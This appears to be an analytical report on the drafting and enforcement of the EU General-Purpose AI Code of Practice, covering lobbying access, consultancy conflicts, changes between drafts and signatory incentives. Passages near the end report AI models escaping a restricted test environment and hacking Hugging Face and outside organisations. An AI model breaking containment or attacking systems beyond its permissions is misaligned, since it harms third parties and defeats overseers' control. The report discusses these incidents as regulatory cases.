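The AI Office invited applications in July 2024 and set different conditions for different groups. The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) required providers to operate in the EU or show genuine plans to do so. Civil society and rightsholder organisations had to have a physical presence in the EU and show that they represented a wider group. Academics and other independent experts needed only relevant expertise.

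Those who qualified formed a "plenary", which met online and had four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risks, the serious risks that the most capable models may pose. One of these groups dealt with how to identify and assess the risks, another with how to reduce them by technical means, and the third with how companies should manage them internally. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and these experts wrote the drafts. They worked unpaid and had to be free of any interest that could affect their impartiality.

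| Version | Published | Written comments due | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, including Christmas and New Year |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | 19 days |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | – | – |

All participants could comment in writing, and the chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that each working group had about 300 people, but only ten, selected in advance, could speak at a meeting. The others could answer polls and submit written questions.

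Providers had all of these options and also met the chairs in separate workshops during each drafting round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before there was a draft. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that participants would speak under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to share high-level minutes with everyone in the plenary. The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* put the fourth round of provider workshops in late March 2025, when civil society organisations had not yet had a workshop of their own.

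Some participants also met the chairs individually. Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, published his meetings in Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*, which has 34 entries, including lectures and talks with governments. At least nine are meetings with companies that develop or host AI models, among them OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Peukert also met the German press agency twice, the picture agency Getty Images, associations of music and scientific publishers, and the non-profit Open Future. His individual meetings with companies about the second draft began on 16 January, the day after written comments closed. Anyone who got a meeting, whether a technology company or a rightsholder, could therefore keep making their case after the deadline had passed for everyone else.

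### Complaints from every side

Industry complained first. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, held a meeting about the Code in October 2024, before the first draft came out. In *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024), CCIA objected that providers made up only 5% of participants in the drafting, which it thought might contradict the AI Act. In CCIA's reading, the Act says that providers should "participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while others only "may support" the process. In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

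CCIA overstated its legal point. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office "may invite" providers to participate, so it doesn't have to include them either. MediaLaws makes the opposite mistake, quoting Article 56 as calling for the "involvement of all interested parties". The article instead requires the AI Office to aim for codes that take due account of those parties' needs and interests, which it could do without inviting them to workshops.

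The main complaint from the other side came on 30 April 2025, when Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that investigate corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*. The report draws on interviews with participants, some anonymous, and on confidential lobbying papers. It counts fifteen US companies among those invited to the provider workshops, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources told the two groups that participants never received the promised minutes.

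Participants also said they could do little in the larger meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings, they could react with emojis but could not write comments or unmute themselves. Nicole Pfister Fetz, head of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up later to find allies. Without a list, small organisations had difficulty agreeing on which questions to vote for.

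Campaigners had long asked for a workshop of their own. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs said they planned to invite civil society and downstream industry (companies that build products on other companies' models) to additional workshops. The civil society workshop took place, but Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials at the workshop said only minor changes were still possible.

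The Commission rejected the accusation of favouritism, but its own documents show that providers had preferential access. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. However, the AI Office's call for applications offered providers workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

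A better defence is that providers have to follow the Code, so the chairs needed to know which measures would work. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act did not require. This defence justifies the workshops but not the missing minutes. Minutes would have let other participants answer what the companies said. If the sources are right about the minutes, the AI Office broke its own promise where outsiders most needed reassurance.

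The legal scholar Martin Ebers raises a different objection in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), arguing that the process had no proper procedural rules. A separate EU regulation governs how standards bodies write technical standards, but for the Code the AI Office had only the vague wording of Article 56. Ebers thinks this matters because courts would probably treat an approved Code as part of EU law. His complaint that the drafting went ahead without input from the European Parliament or oversight by member states goes too far, since the chairs presented the first draft to national experts in November 2024 and discussed their work with a parliamentary working group in December. His main point still holds, however, because neither meeting gave anyone an enforceable right to a hearing or an explanation.

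Critics also disagreed about whose side the thirteen chairs were on, and those who disliked the drafts for different reasons found different grounds for suspecting them. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warns that the Code could hamper innovation. Ebers objected that many of the academics leading the work had no legal expertise, and MediaLaws reports unease that some chairs were neither EU citizens nor affiliated with EU institutions.

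### The hired consultancies

The AI Office also hired a consortium to support the drafting: Wavestone, a French consultancy; Intellera, an Italian one; and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while working for the AI Office. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, which paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

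How much these ties matter depends on what the consultants did. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants managed relations with participants, prepared meetings by collecting questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Booking meetings gives a consultant little influence over a rule, but summarising hundreds of comments gives more, because a chair short of time may read only the summary. No source claims that a consultant distorted a summary. Wavestone would not say which tasks the consortium performed, and the other two firms did not reply.

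Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, told the investigators that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought they were not illegal but could be a problem politically or democratically. He considered it important to know whether the consortium had declared its ties and whether the Commission had checked them. The Commission had asked bidders to state any conflict, but it did not answer the investigators before they published.

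In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that they argued the Commission should have rejected any consultancy with a vested commercial interest. The Ombudsman had already warned, in a 2020 case, about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market they advise on. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) adds that the groups said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions.

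The consultancies' ties are on record, but the conflict of interest remains an allegation, and the Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on this complaint. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three AI inquiries that were open in 2026, and none concerns the consultancies. One examined possible gaps between the Act and the Code, including on energy use. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman closed an inquiry on that subject in October 2026.

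### Three provisions through the drafts

Preferential access does not show that companies changed the Code. A better test is to compare what they asked for with what the chairs did next.

| Provision | Before the third draft | What industry wanted | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the second draft's list of systemic risks, which providers must assess | Google and Microsoft wanted it among the optional risks | Among the risks "for potential consideration" |
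| Copyright in datasets from third parties | "Copyright due diligence" | Google and Microsoft said the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| External risk assessment | Industry had objected to third-party audits since October 2024 | CCIA said lawmakers had already rejected it | Still required |

The change on discrimination looks most like the result of lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked for it in identical words, which suggests that the companies coordinated or copied from the same text. The investigators obtained papers that the companies had sent to national governments, but these don't show how the request reached the chairs or whether the chairs relied on it.

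The chairs also had a possible legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risks as those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate, for example when it sorts job applications. But the definition also covers serious effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale, so the chairs could have left discrimination where it was. Both versions were defensible, and lobbying is most likely to matter and hardest to prove in such cases. The groups that wanted the stronger version also suffered the kind of loss that Folger's research links to the most discontent.

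The evidence on copyright is more mixed. Under the second draft, companies would have had to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others, while under the third they would only have had to make reasonable efforts to obtain information. The third draft also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The Commission described the new copyright section as the core measures of the second draft "in a simplified and clearer form", which gives little indication of these changes.

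Ebers, however, thought that even the weaker wording went beyond the law. The third draft asked companies to find out whether whoever collected a dataset had followed robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what automated crawlers may visit. He found no such duty in the Act, nor any duty to reduce the risk that products built on a model will infringe copyright. If the chairs accepted his reading, they would have softened these measures even without lobbying. Companies and an outside lawyer can ask for the same change for different reasons, so readers can't tell from the text alone whose argument persuaded the chairs.

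Open Future's experience shows that a meeting may achieve little. It met Peukert on 26 February, two weeks before the third draft, and then criticised that draft for not covering many ways of collecting data, including downloading pirated books. The final Code does commit signatories to excluding known piracy websites when they collect data, which addresses at least part of this concern.

Industry did not get its way on external assessment, at least up to the third draft, which required providers of the most capable models to have outside evaluators assess the risks before release. Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on a site that CCIA runs, called this one of several measures without a legal basis, and Ebers agreed that the Act did not impose it. If the workshops had let companies dictate the text, this requirement would have been an obvious one to remove.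 But a participant from a non-profit organisation told the investigators that companies had resisted it much less than the copyright rules, so they may have used their influence elsewhere.

Political pressure may also explain why the third draft was softer. The Commission had made competitiveness a priority, and in February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would create no "extra burden". Companies could also threaten not to sign. That threat would have worked without any private workshop, because it depended on how much the Commission wanted their signatures. The US government's letter against the Code, which became public in late April, probably came too late to affect the 11 March draft.

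*Regulating AI Agents*, a March 2026 paper, concludes that industry participation shaped the Code "to a significant extent". This is plausible, but the paper cites a critical article by Nemitz and Oueslati in its discussion of the Code, so it is not wholly independent of the earlier accusations. The record supports a narrower conclusion: two important provisions moved in the direction companies wanted and a third did not, and the first two changes could have other explanations.

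### After the comments closed

The chairs finished the Code without publishing a fourth draft for comment, and the final text came out more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May. Outsiders could see least of the drafting during this period. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati accused the Commission of holding bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and giving them exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Oueslati worked on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit. They argued that some officials had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, which allowed companies to weaken it by holding out.

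Their article is an opinion piece that does not name a source for the exclusive access or identify a provision that changed as a result, so the late concessions are harder to assess than those in the third draft. Peukert's list shows talks about the third draft with OpenAI in April, but also with the German press agency that month and with scientific publishers in May. The only meetings it records about the final version are with the governments of Germany, Italy and Finland. But the list comes from one co-chair, so it cannot show what Commission officials sent to companies, and it covers only copyright.

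The AI Office planned a workshop to persuade companies to sign the code, according to an internal document that Euronews (2025) saw in late June. A regulator will naturally promote a voluntary code it has written, but to someone who had spent months submitting questions through an online tool, a special event for companies would have looked like further preferential treatment.

### Who stayed and who left

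No published evidence shows an overall fall in good-faith participation during the drafting. The Commission counted nearly 1,000 participants in September 2024 and around 1,000 in March 2025, but these figures include any members who did not attend meetings or submit comments. The first draft received 354 comments, but the Commission's announcement of the third draft does not give a figure for the second. Any fall could also have several causes, since the second comment period ran over Christmas and many civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow everything.

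Some civil society organisations walked out, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which doesn't say how many. It names only Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group that had warned that AI models threatened people's access to reliable information through deepfakes, propaganda and errors. Reporters Without Borders may therefore have left because of what the drafts contained, whatever it thought of the provider workshops.

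Other critics stayed and protested. The European Writers' Council sent Virkkunen a private complaint about a "rushed procedure" and spoke to the investigators. After the investigators' report came out, the Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) endorsed the findings and called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Article 19 remained active in the discussions while van der Geest criticised them. Civil society organisations also wrote to Virkkunen to object that the third draft made measures against abuses of fundamental rights voluntary. These responses are closer to Gamson's prediction that distrust can mobilise people than to the example of the small firm's owner who gives up, although these critics are professional campaigners with more practice at protest than most small firms.

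An anonymous civil society representative told the investigators, "If we keep engaging in the process, they get to rubber stamp it," but also feared that leaving would result in even lower minimum standards. This is direct evidence that the worry about lending a process credibility is real, which the research on American rulemaking could not provide. The representative was still taking part, apparently because the fear of a worse Code outweighed that worry.

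Providers also stayed in the drafting process despite their complaints. CCIA (2024) had warned before the drafting began that companies might rely on their own compliance methods if they found the procedure unattractive. Meta said early in 2025 that it would not sign the Code without significant changes, though it met Peukert in January to discuss the second draft. It refused to sign the final version, complaining of "over-reach". It said it objected to the Code's requirements, and nothing suggests that it refused because it thought officials favoured a rival.

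Some participants and observers were satisfied. Partnership on AI, which Access Now had left in 2020, had contributed to the Code since September 2024 and welcomed the final version. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) praises a "transparent, inclusive process" that other governments can learn from. It also records the accusations of privileged access and recommends that the AI Office help produce a public account of how it handled them, including which meetings should be open. Neither Partnership on AI nor Chatham House reports how the roughly 350 organisations outside the provider workshops felt about their treatment.

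Nemitz and Oueslati predicted "significant damage" to civic engagement if participants saw their work give way to the preferences of a few companies. The drafting could not test that prediction, because participants who had already worked on the Code for months had a strong reason to finish. A revision of the Code would test it better, since organisations such as the European Writers' Council would have to decide again whether to take part.

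## Where do signing the Code and enforcing the AI Act leave room for favour, real or suspected?

The Commission openly promises better treatment to providers that sign the Code, so such treatment is not in itself a sign of favouritism. Favouritism would mean treating a company better than the published rules and reasons allow. Outsiders would struggle to notice this because the AI Office deals with companies largely through confidential documents and private conversations.

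### Two ways to show compliance

Under Article 53(4) of the AI Act, a provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its documentation and copyright duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. Article 55(2) offers the same choice for the extra duties on models with systemic risk, such as testing them and reporting serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording.

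Signing the Code protects a provider less than following a harmonised standard would. A provider that follows a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so officials who think it broke the Act have to show why. Signatories get no such presumption, and the Commission can still find that they broke the Act.

As CCIA pointed out during the drafting, Article 56(3) lets model providers "participate" in drawing up a code, while others "may support the process". Those others include downstream providers, even though they depend on the documentation that model providers must supply. This wording gives some legal basis for the separate provider workshops, but a campaign group could also reasonably read it as giving campaigners a lesser role.

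The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, left all these provisions alone but changed who judges whether a code is adequate. It took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Before then, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, made that judgment together. Under the final text (Council of the EU, 2026), the Commission makes it, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and must publish its assessment.

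The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. This should ease Ebers's worry that courts would treat an approved Code as part of EU law. But the Commission, which includes the AI Office, now organises the drafting of codes, judges the result, recruits signatories and enforces the Act against companies that refuse to sign. People who already think the Commission cares too much about signatures have a weaker outside check to rely on.

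### Questions, tests and fines

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) lists four:

- requesting information (Article 91);
- evaluating a model (Article 92);
- requesting measures from a provider, such as reducing a risk or recalling the model (Article 93);
- imposing fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

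Officials can also invite a provider to a structured dialogue, and under Article 93(3) the Commission can make the provider's commitments legally binding. A case can therefore end in an agreement instead of a fine.

The ceiling on fines is proportionally much higher for small companies. A provider with a turnover of €20 million could in theory have to pay €15 million, or 75% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €100 billion could have to pay at most 3%. The Commission may treat commitments a company has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor. It has not said in the guidelines how much this would reduce a fine, so a small provider may feel more pressure to sign than a large one.

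The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for using these powers. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Officials may demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They may also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what they do. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. The Commission "may" open proceedings that could lead to a fine, but nothing in the regulation obliges it to.

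### What a signatory gains and gives up

The table combines the Commission's guidelines with its answers to companies' questions in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| | Signatory | Provider that has not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follows the Code | Reports its own measures and explains how they satisfy the Act |
| What officials monitor | Mainly whether it keeps to the Code | Whether its own measures are adequate |
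| Requests for information and model access | No warning of extra requests | May receive more, throughout the model's life |
| Delays soon after signing | AI Office assumes good faith and offers help | No equivalent promise |
| Fines | Code commitments may reduce them | No Code commitments to count |

The European Commission promised on the page for its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* that the AI Office would support all providers, "especially Code of Practice signatories". In its invitation to companies, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it advertised "streamlined compliance".

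In return, a signatory gives up some freedom to choose its own methods and commits to specific measures that officials can check one by one. Providers of the most advanced models must also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits for that part of the Act. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will invite them to sign again if the text changes.

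The Act itself requires little of this difference in treatment. The promise of trust and the warning about extra questions come from guidance that the Commission can amend without a new law. The Commission says it will have to ask non-signatories more questions because it will know less about how they comply. This reason is sensible and, in principle, testable. If a non-signatory explains its measures fully and still gets far more questions than a signatory with a similar model, a lack of information cannot explain the difference.

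The Commission also suggests that non-signatories carry out a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with those in the Code. A company that rejected the Code because it thought it went beyond the law may therefore still have to justify its measures by comparison with the Code.

### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025 (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. They included most of the largest American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and smaller European ones such as Aleph Alpha, Mistral AI and Pleias.

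The number may be lower for reasons other than companies leaving in protest. The Commission lists only signatories that agree to publicity, and new names can take time to appear. A company may also have closed, or found that the rules for general-purpose models didn't apply to it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. In July 2025 xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

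Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that went far beyond the Act's scope, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Companies can use a legal argument to hide a grievance, but Ebers had made a similar objection to the third draft. Neither xAI nor Meta gave favouritism as a reason.

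Two companies are too few to support a general conclusion, and others may have declined to sign without saying so. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, are not on the list. They could have commercial, political or legal reasons, or may see no benefit in signing. The theory of suspicion and withdrawal best describes small providers, but they are also the least likely to announce a decision not to sign a voluntary code.

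Signatures are weak evidence of trust, or of what Levi calls contingent consent. A company that thinks the AI Office favours its rivals might still sign to avoid extra questions and reduce the risk of a large fine. The Commission's incentives lead more companies to sign, but they also make it harder to tell why each one did.

### Four decisions, four suspicious observers

The AI Office has discretion in at least four compliance decisions: whom to question first, what counts as adequate alternative compliance, how long to stay cooperative and what to publish. The table lists suspicions that different observers could have about each one, not accusations that anyone has made.

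| Decision | Signatory | Non-signatory | Small provider | Civil society group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to question first | Officials are using its own disclosures against it | Officials are punishing it for refusing | Officials choose companies that can't afford to fight | Officials avoid the companies whose signatures they wanted |
| What counts as adequate | A company that refused gets the same credit for less work | Officials will accept only a copy of the Code | Approval depends on having a large legal team | Companies are negotiating private exemptions |
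| How long to cooperate | Rivals profit from delay | Only signatories get patience | Large firms get help and small ones get deadlines | Officials will never fine anyone |
| What to publish | Rivals will learn its secrets | Officials publicise its faults and hide those of signatories | Larger firms already know privately what officials expect | Secrecy hides lenient agreements |

Some of these suspicions contradict each other. Signatories may feel punished for being open if officials question them first, and companies that didn't sign may feel punished for refusing if officials start with them. No order would satisfy everyone, so a complaint about the order is weak evidence of bias.

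The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Who received these questions depended on the Act's categories, not on whether a company had signed the Code. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he has seen the AI Office's supervision first-hand, but he could also gain clients if the requests seem demanding.

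The AI Office has to be selective because it has few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July 2026. Two months later, the New York Times put its AI safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In a recital to the Omnibus, legislators asked the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, including enough permanent experts, but recitals explain a law and don't create binding duties.

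Selective checking can also make a fair regulator look biased. Suppose there are 20 signatories and 20 other providers, and five in each group have broken a rule. Officials know less about the non-signatories, so they examine twelve of them and only four signatories. On average they will find three offenders among the non-signatories and one among the signatories, even though both groups break the rules at the same rate. Some observers will wrongly conclude that companies which refuse to sign are less responsible, and others will wrongly conclude that officials are punishing them for refusing.

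Deciding fairly what counts as adequate compliance is harder. If the AI Office accepts much less from Meta than the Code requires, signatories will have taken on extra work for little reason. If it demands an equivalent for every measure in the Code, the Code becomes compulsory in practice, although the Omnibus removed the legal means of extending it to everyone. A middle course would be to ask whether a company's measures achieve what the Act requires, whatever the Code prescribes, but this leaves the most room for judgement and therefore for suspicion of favour.

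With fewer lawyers than a large company, a small provider must either adopt a long code that it may have had little part in writing or explain why its own methods are just as good. The Act reduces the burden somewhat. It requires reporting commitments in a code to reflect differences in size, and it exempts providers of free, open-source models from most documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risks. A small company that sells access to a closed model cannot use that exemption.

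Mätzler describes the AI Office's supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also promised in its guidelines to give "particular consideration" to companies releasing their first model with systemic risk, so that they could reach the market in time. This helps newcomers, whereas Stigler expected a captured regulator to keep them out. It may also help some very large companies that started late.

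The Commission can spend years persuading a company and still fine it. It has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information or invitation to a dialogue restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. A campaign group that sees no result after three years therefore can't tell whether officials are still persuading the company or have quietly dropped the matter.

The rules on information favour the company under investigation. It can see the Commission's file after receiving the preliminary findings, though often only outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts. It can also object if it doubts the independence of an expert the Commission appoints to test its model. The regulation gives rivals and civil society groups neither right.

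Complainants have unequal rights too. Anyone can report a suspected breach to the AI Office, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. But before the Commission closes proceedings that followed a complaint, the regulation requires it to hear the complainant only if the complainant is a downstream provider, so a consumer group has no right to be heard. The regulation also does not require the Commission to announce that it has opened or closed proceedings.

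There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A company facing a fine needs to see the evidence against it, but if that evidence were public, rivals could exploit the company's trade secrets and criminals could exploit its security weaknesses. Publicity could also damage a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong. These are better reasons for withholding documents than for withholding the fact that a case has ended.

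### The dispute over energy data

The Act and the Code may also differ in what they require, which could give signatories an advantage without any official favouring them. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development, while the Code seemed to exempt them in some circumstances (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026).

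If the complaint was right, a signatory and a non-signatory that both lacked the same energy figures could be treated differently. The signatory would have followed a Code that the Commission considers adequate, while the non-signatory would have to satisfy the Act directly. The exemption may have an innocent purpose, since a provider that rents computing power may not know how much electricity it used. As the Ombudsman describes it, the complaint was about this mismatch and did not allege favouritism.

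The Commission told the complainant that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it. If so, a company that gets a favourable clause into the final draft will keep it unless the Commission rejects the whole Code. This makes influence over a single clause more valuable and gives outsiders more reason to worry about who met the drafters.

The Ombudsman asked the Commission to clarify why it could not assess individual parts of the Code. Article 56(6) requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the Act's obligations, which seems to mean checking them one at a time. The Commission's position could still make sense, because it might be able to find that an obligation is missing without having the power to rewrite the text. The Ombudsman also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the Code general validity, as the complainant had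 suggested. The Omnibus removed that option in July. In October 2026 the Ombudsman closed an inquiry on the subject and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims for energy data.

### Are companies helping to make the rules?

Critics who accept that every signatory is treated equally may still object to how much the system relies on companies. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) argue in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* that combining a binding Act with a voluntary Code makes large technology companies a "co-producer" of the regulation they are subject to. They compared the Act and the Code with ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, coding each text for features such as which risks it names and whom it makes responsible.

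Oleart and Flores Moleón found that the Code gives signatories much of the work of governing AI. A signatory writes its own safety framework, defines which systemic risks are acceptable, tests its model against those criteria and documents the results for the AI Office. They think this turns political questions about AI into technical ones, so that people come to trust a model because its provider has filled in the right documents rather than because the public has debated whether and how companies should use it. The 2019 guidelines gave citizens and civil society a larger role than the Code does.

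The Signatory Taskforce gives its members preferential access by design. They can discuss what a vague commitment means with the officials who will later judge whether they kept it. Signatories set up the taskforce to help apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that, according to the Commission, most signatories have joined. The Commission does, however, publish the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members.

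Oleart and Flores Moleón show how the texts divide responsibility, but the division alone cannot show that companies caused it. They refer to "regulatory capture by Big Tech companies" as if earlier research had established it, but their comparison does not test what officials would have written without lobbying. Even a regulator with no industry contacts might ask companies to assess their own models first, because companies know the most about their models and can test them before anyone else. A safety framework that a company writes itself can still be strict if officials are willing to reject a weak one.

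They do point out that enforcement relies on companies cooperating, and that the AI Office will want to keep signatories, which can withdraw whenever they like. This dependence could lead to favour later, but it is limited because a company that leaves the Code remains subject to the Act, and officials can still demand information from it.

### The case for cooperation

The Commission describes its approach as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate". It wants the AI Office to have informal contact with providers while they are still training a model, when fixing a problem is easier than after release. It also notes that outside evaluators are new and may use inconsistent methods. A strict regulator might therefore fine companies for failing early tests that later turn out to be unreliable.

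Cooperation may also give officials information that they can't get through their formal powers. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times report, the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. If so, officials may have to rely partly on companies' goodwill to learn about some of the most dangerous incidents. The link between praise and improvement in Australian nursing homes modestly supports a friendly approach, although those inspectors could see a home's faults for themselves.

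An incident in July 2026 showed the weakness of relying on signatories' goodwill. OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. If Benifei was right, OpenAI, a signatory, had not told the AI Office first, although openness is the Commission's main reason for trusting signatories. OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell the Office if the Act did not cover the test.

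Another member of the European Parliament, Axel Voss, said after several such incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Neither politician's criticism is evidence of favour, because an office with about 40 safety staff and an uncertain legal basis could be slow with every company.

By October 2026 the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had signed the full Code, so signing evidently does not protect a company from investigation. Signing could still earn a company more patience or a smaller fine. If the Commission ends the matter without a penalty, critics may see that as a reward for signing, but the Commission might instead have found that the Act does not cover models that escape during testing.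 Outsiders could tell which explanation was right only if the Commission published its reasons.

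## How can perceived legitimacy be measured?

Signatures are weak evidence of trust, so researchers would have to ask companies, and everyone else the Code affects, what they think of the AI Office. But researchers would learn little from a single question about trust, because people can give the same answer for different reasons.

A trust rating alone doesn't show whether someone believes a regulator is captured. Four people might each rate their trust in the AI Office at four out of ten for different reasons. A small firm's owner thinks officials favour large developers. A campaigner thinks the Code is too weak and a lawyer at a large provider thinks it is too strict, but both believe officials acted honestly. A retired teacher has barely heard of the AI Office and gives every public body a four. Of these four people, only the owner believes the regulator is captured.

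### Why one question is not enough

The owner doubts the AI Office's independence from industry, and probably the fairness of its procedures. The campaigner and the lawyer are dissatisfied with the outcome, and the teacher has little trust in government generally. None of them has said whether companies ought to accept the AI Office's decisions. That is a separate belief, since the owner may think officials are biased and still feel obliged to obey the law.

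Scholars of the US Supreme Court long measured its legitimacy by asking people how much confidence they had in its leaders. Gibson, Caldeira and Kenyatta Spence (2003), in *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court*, compared this question with several other measures in a national survey and found that answers partly reflected people's long-term view of the Court but depended more on satisfaction with its current performance. Gibson, in *Performance Evaluations Are Not Legitimacy Judgments*, warns against confusing the two. Similarly, a provider might have less confidence in the AI Office after a large fine but still think officials had the right to impose it.

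Safety audits and benchmarks can't replace a survey either. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that they show how well an AI system performs, but not whether people accept the authority of whoever sets its rules.

### Existing scales

Researchers don't agree on a definition of trust, and *The dimensionality of trust relevant constructs in four institutional domains* describes a "dizzying array of measures". A few scales are useful for studying a regulator, but each measures only some of the five beliefs.

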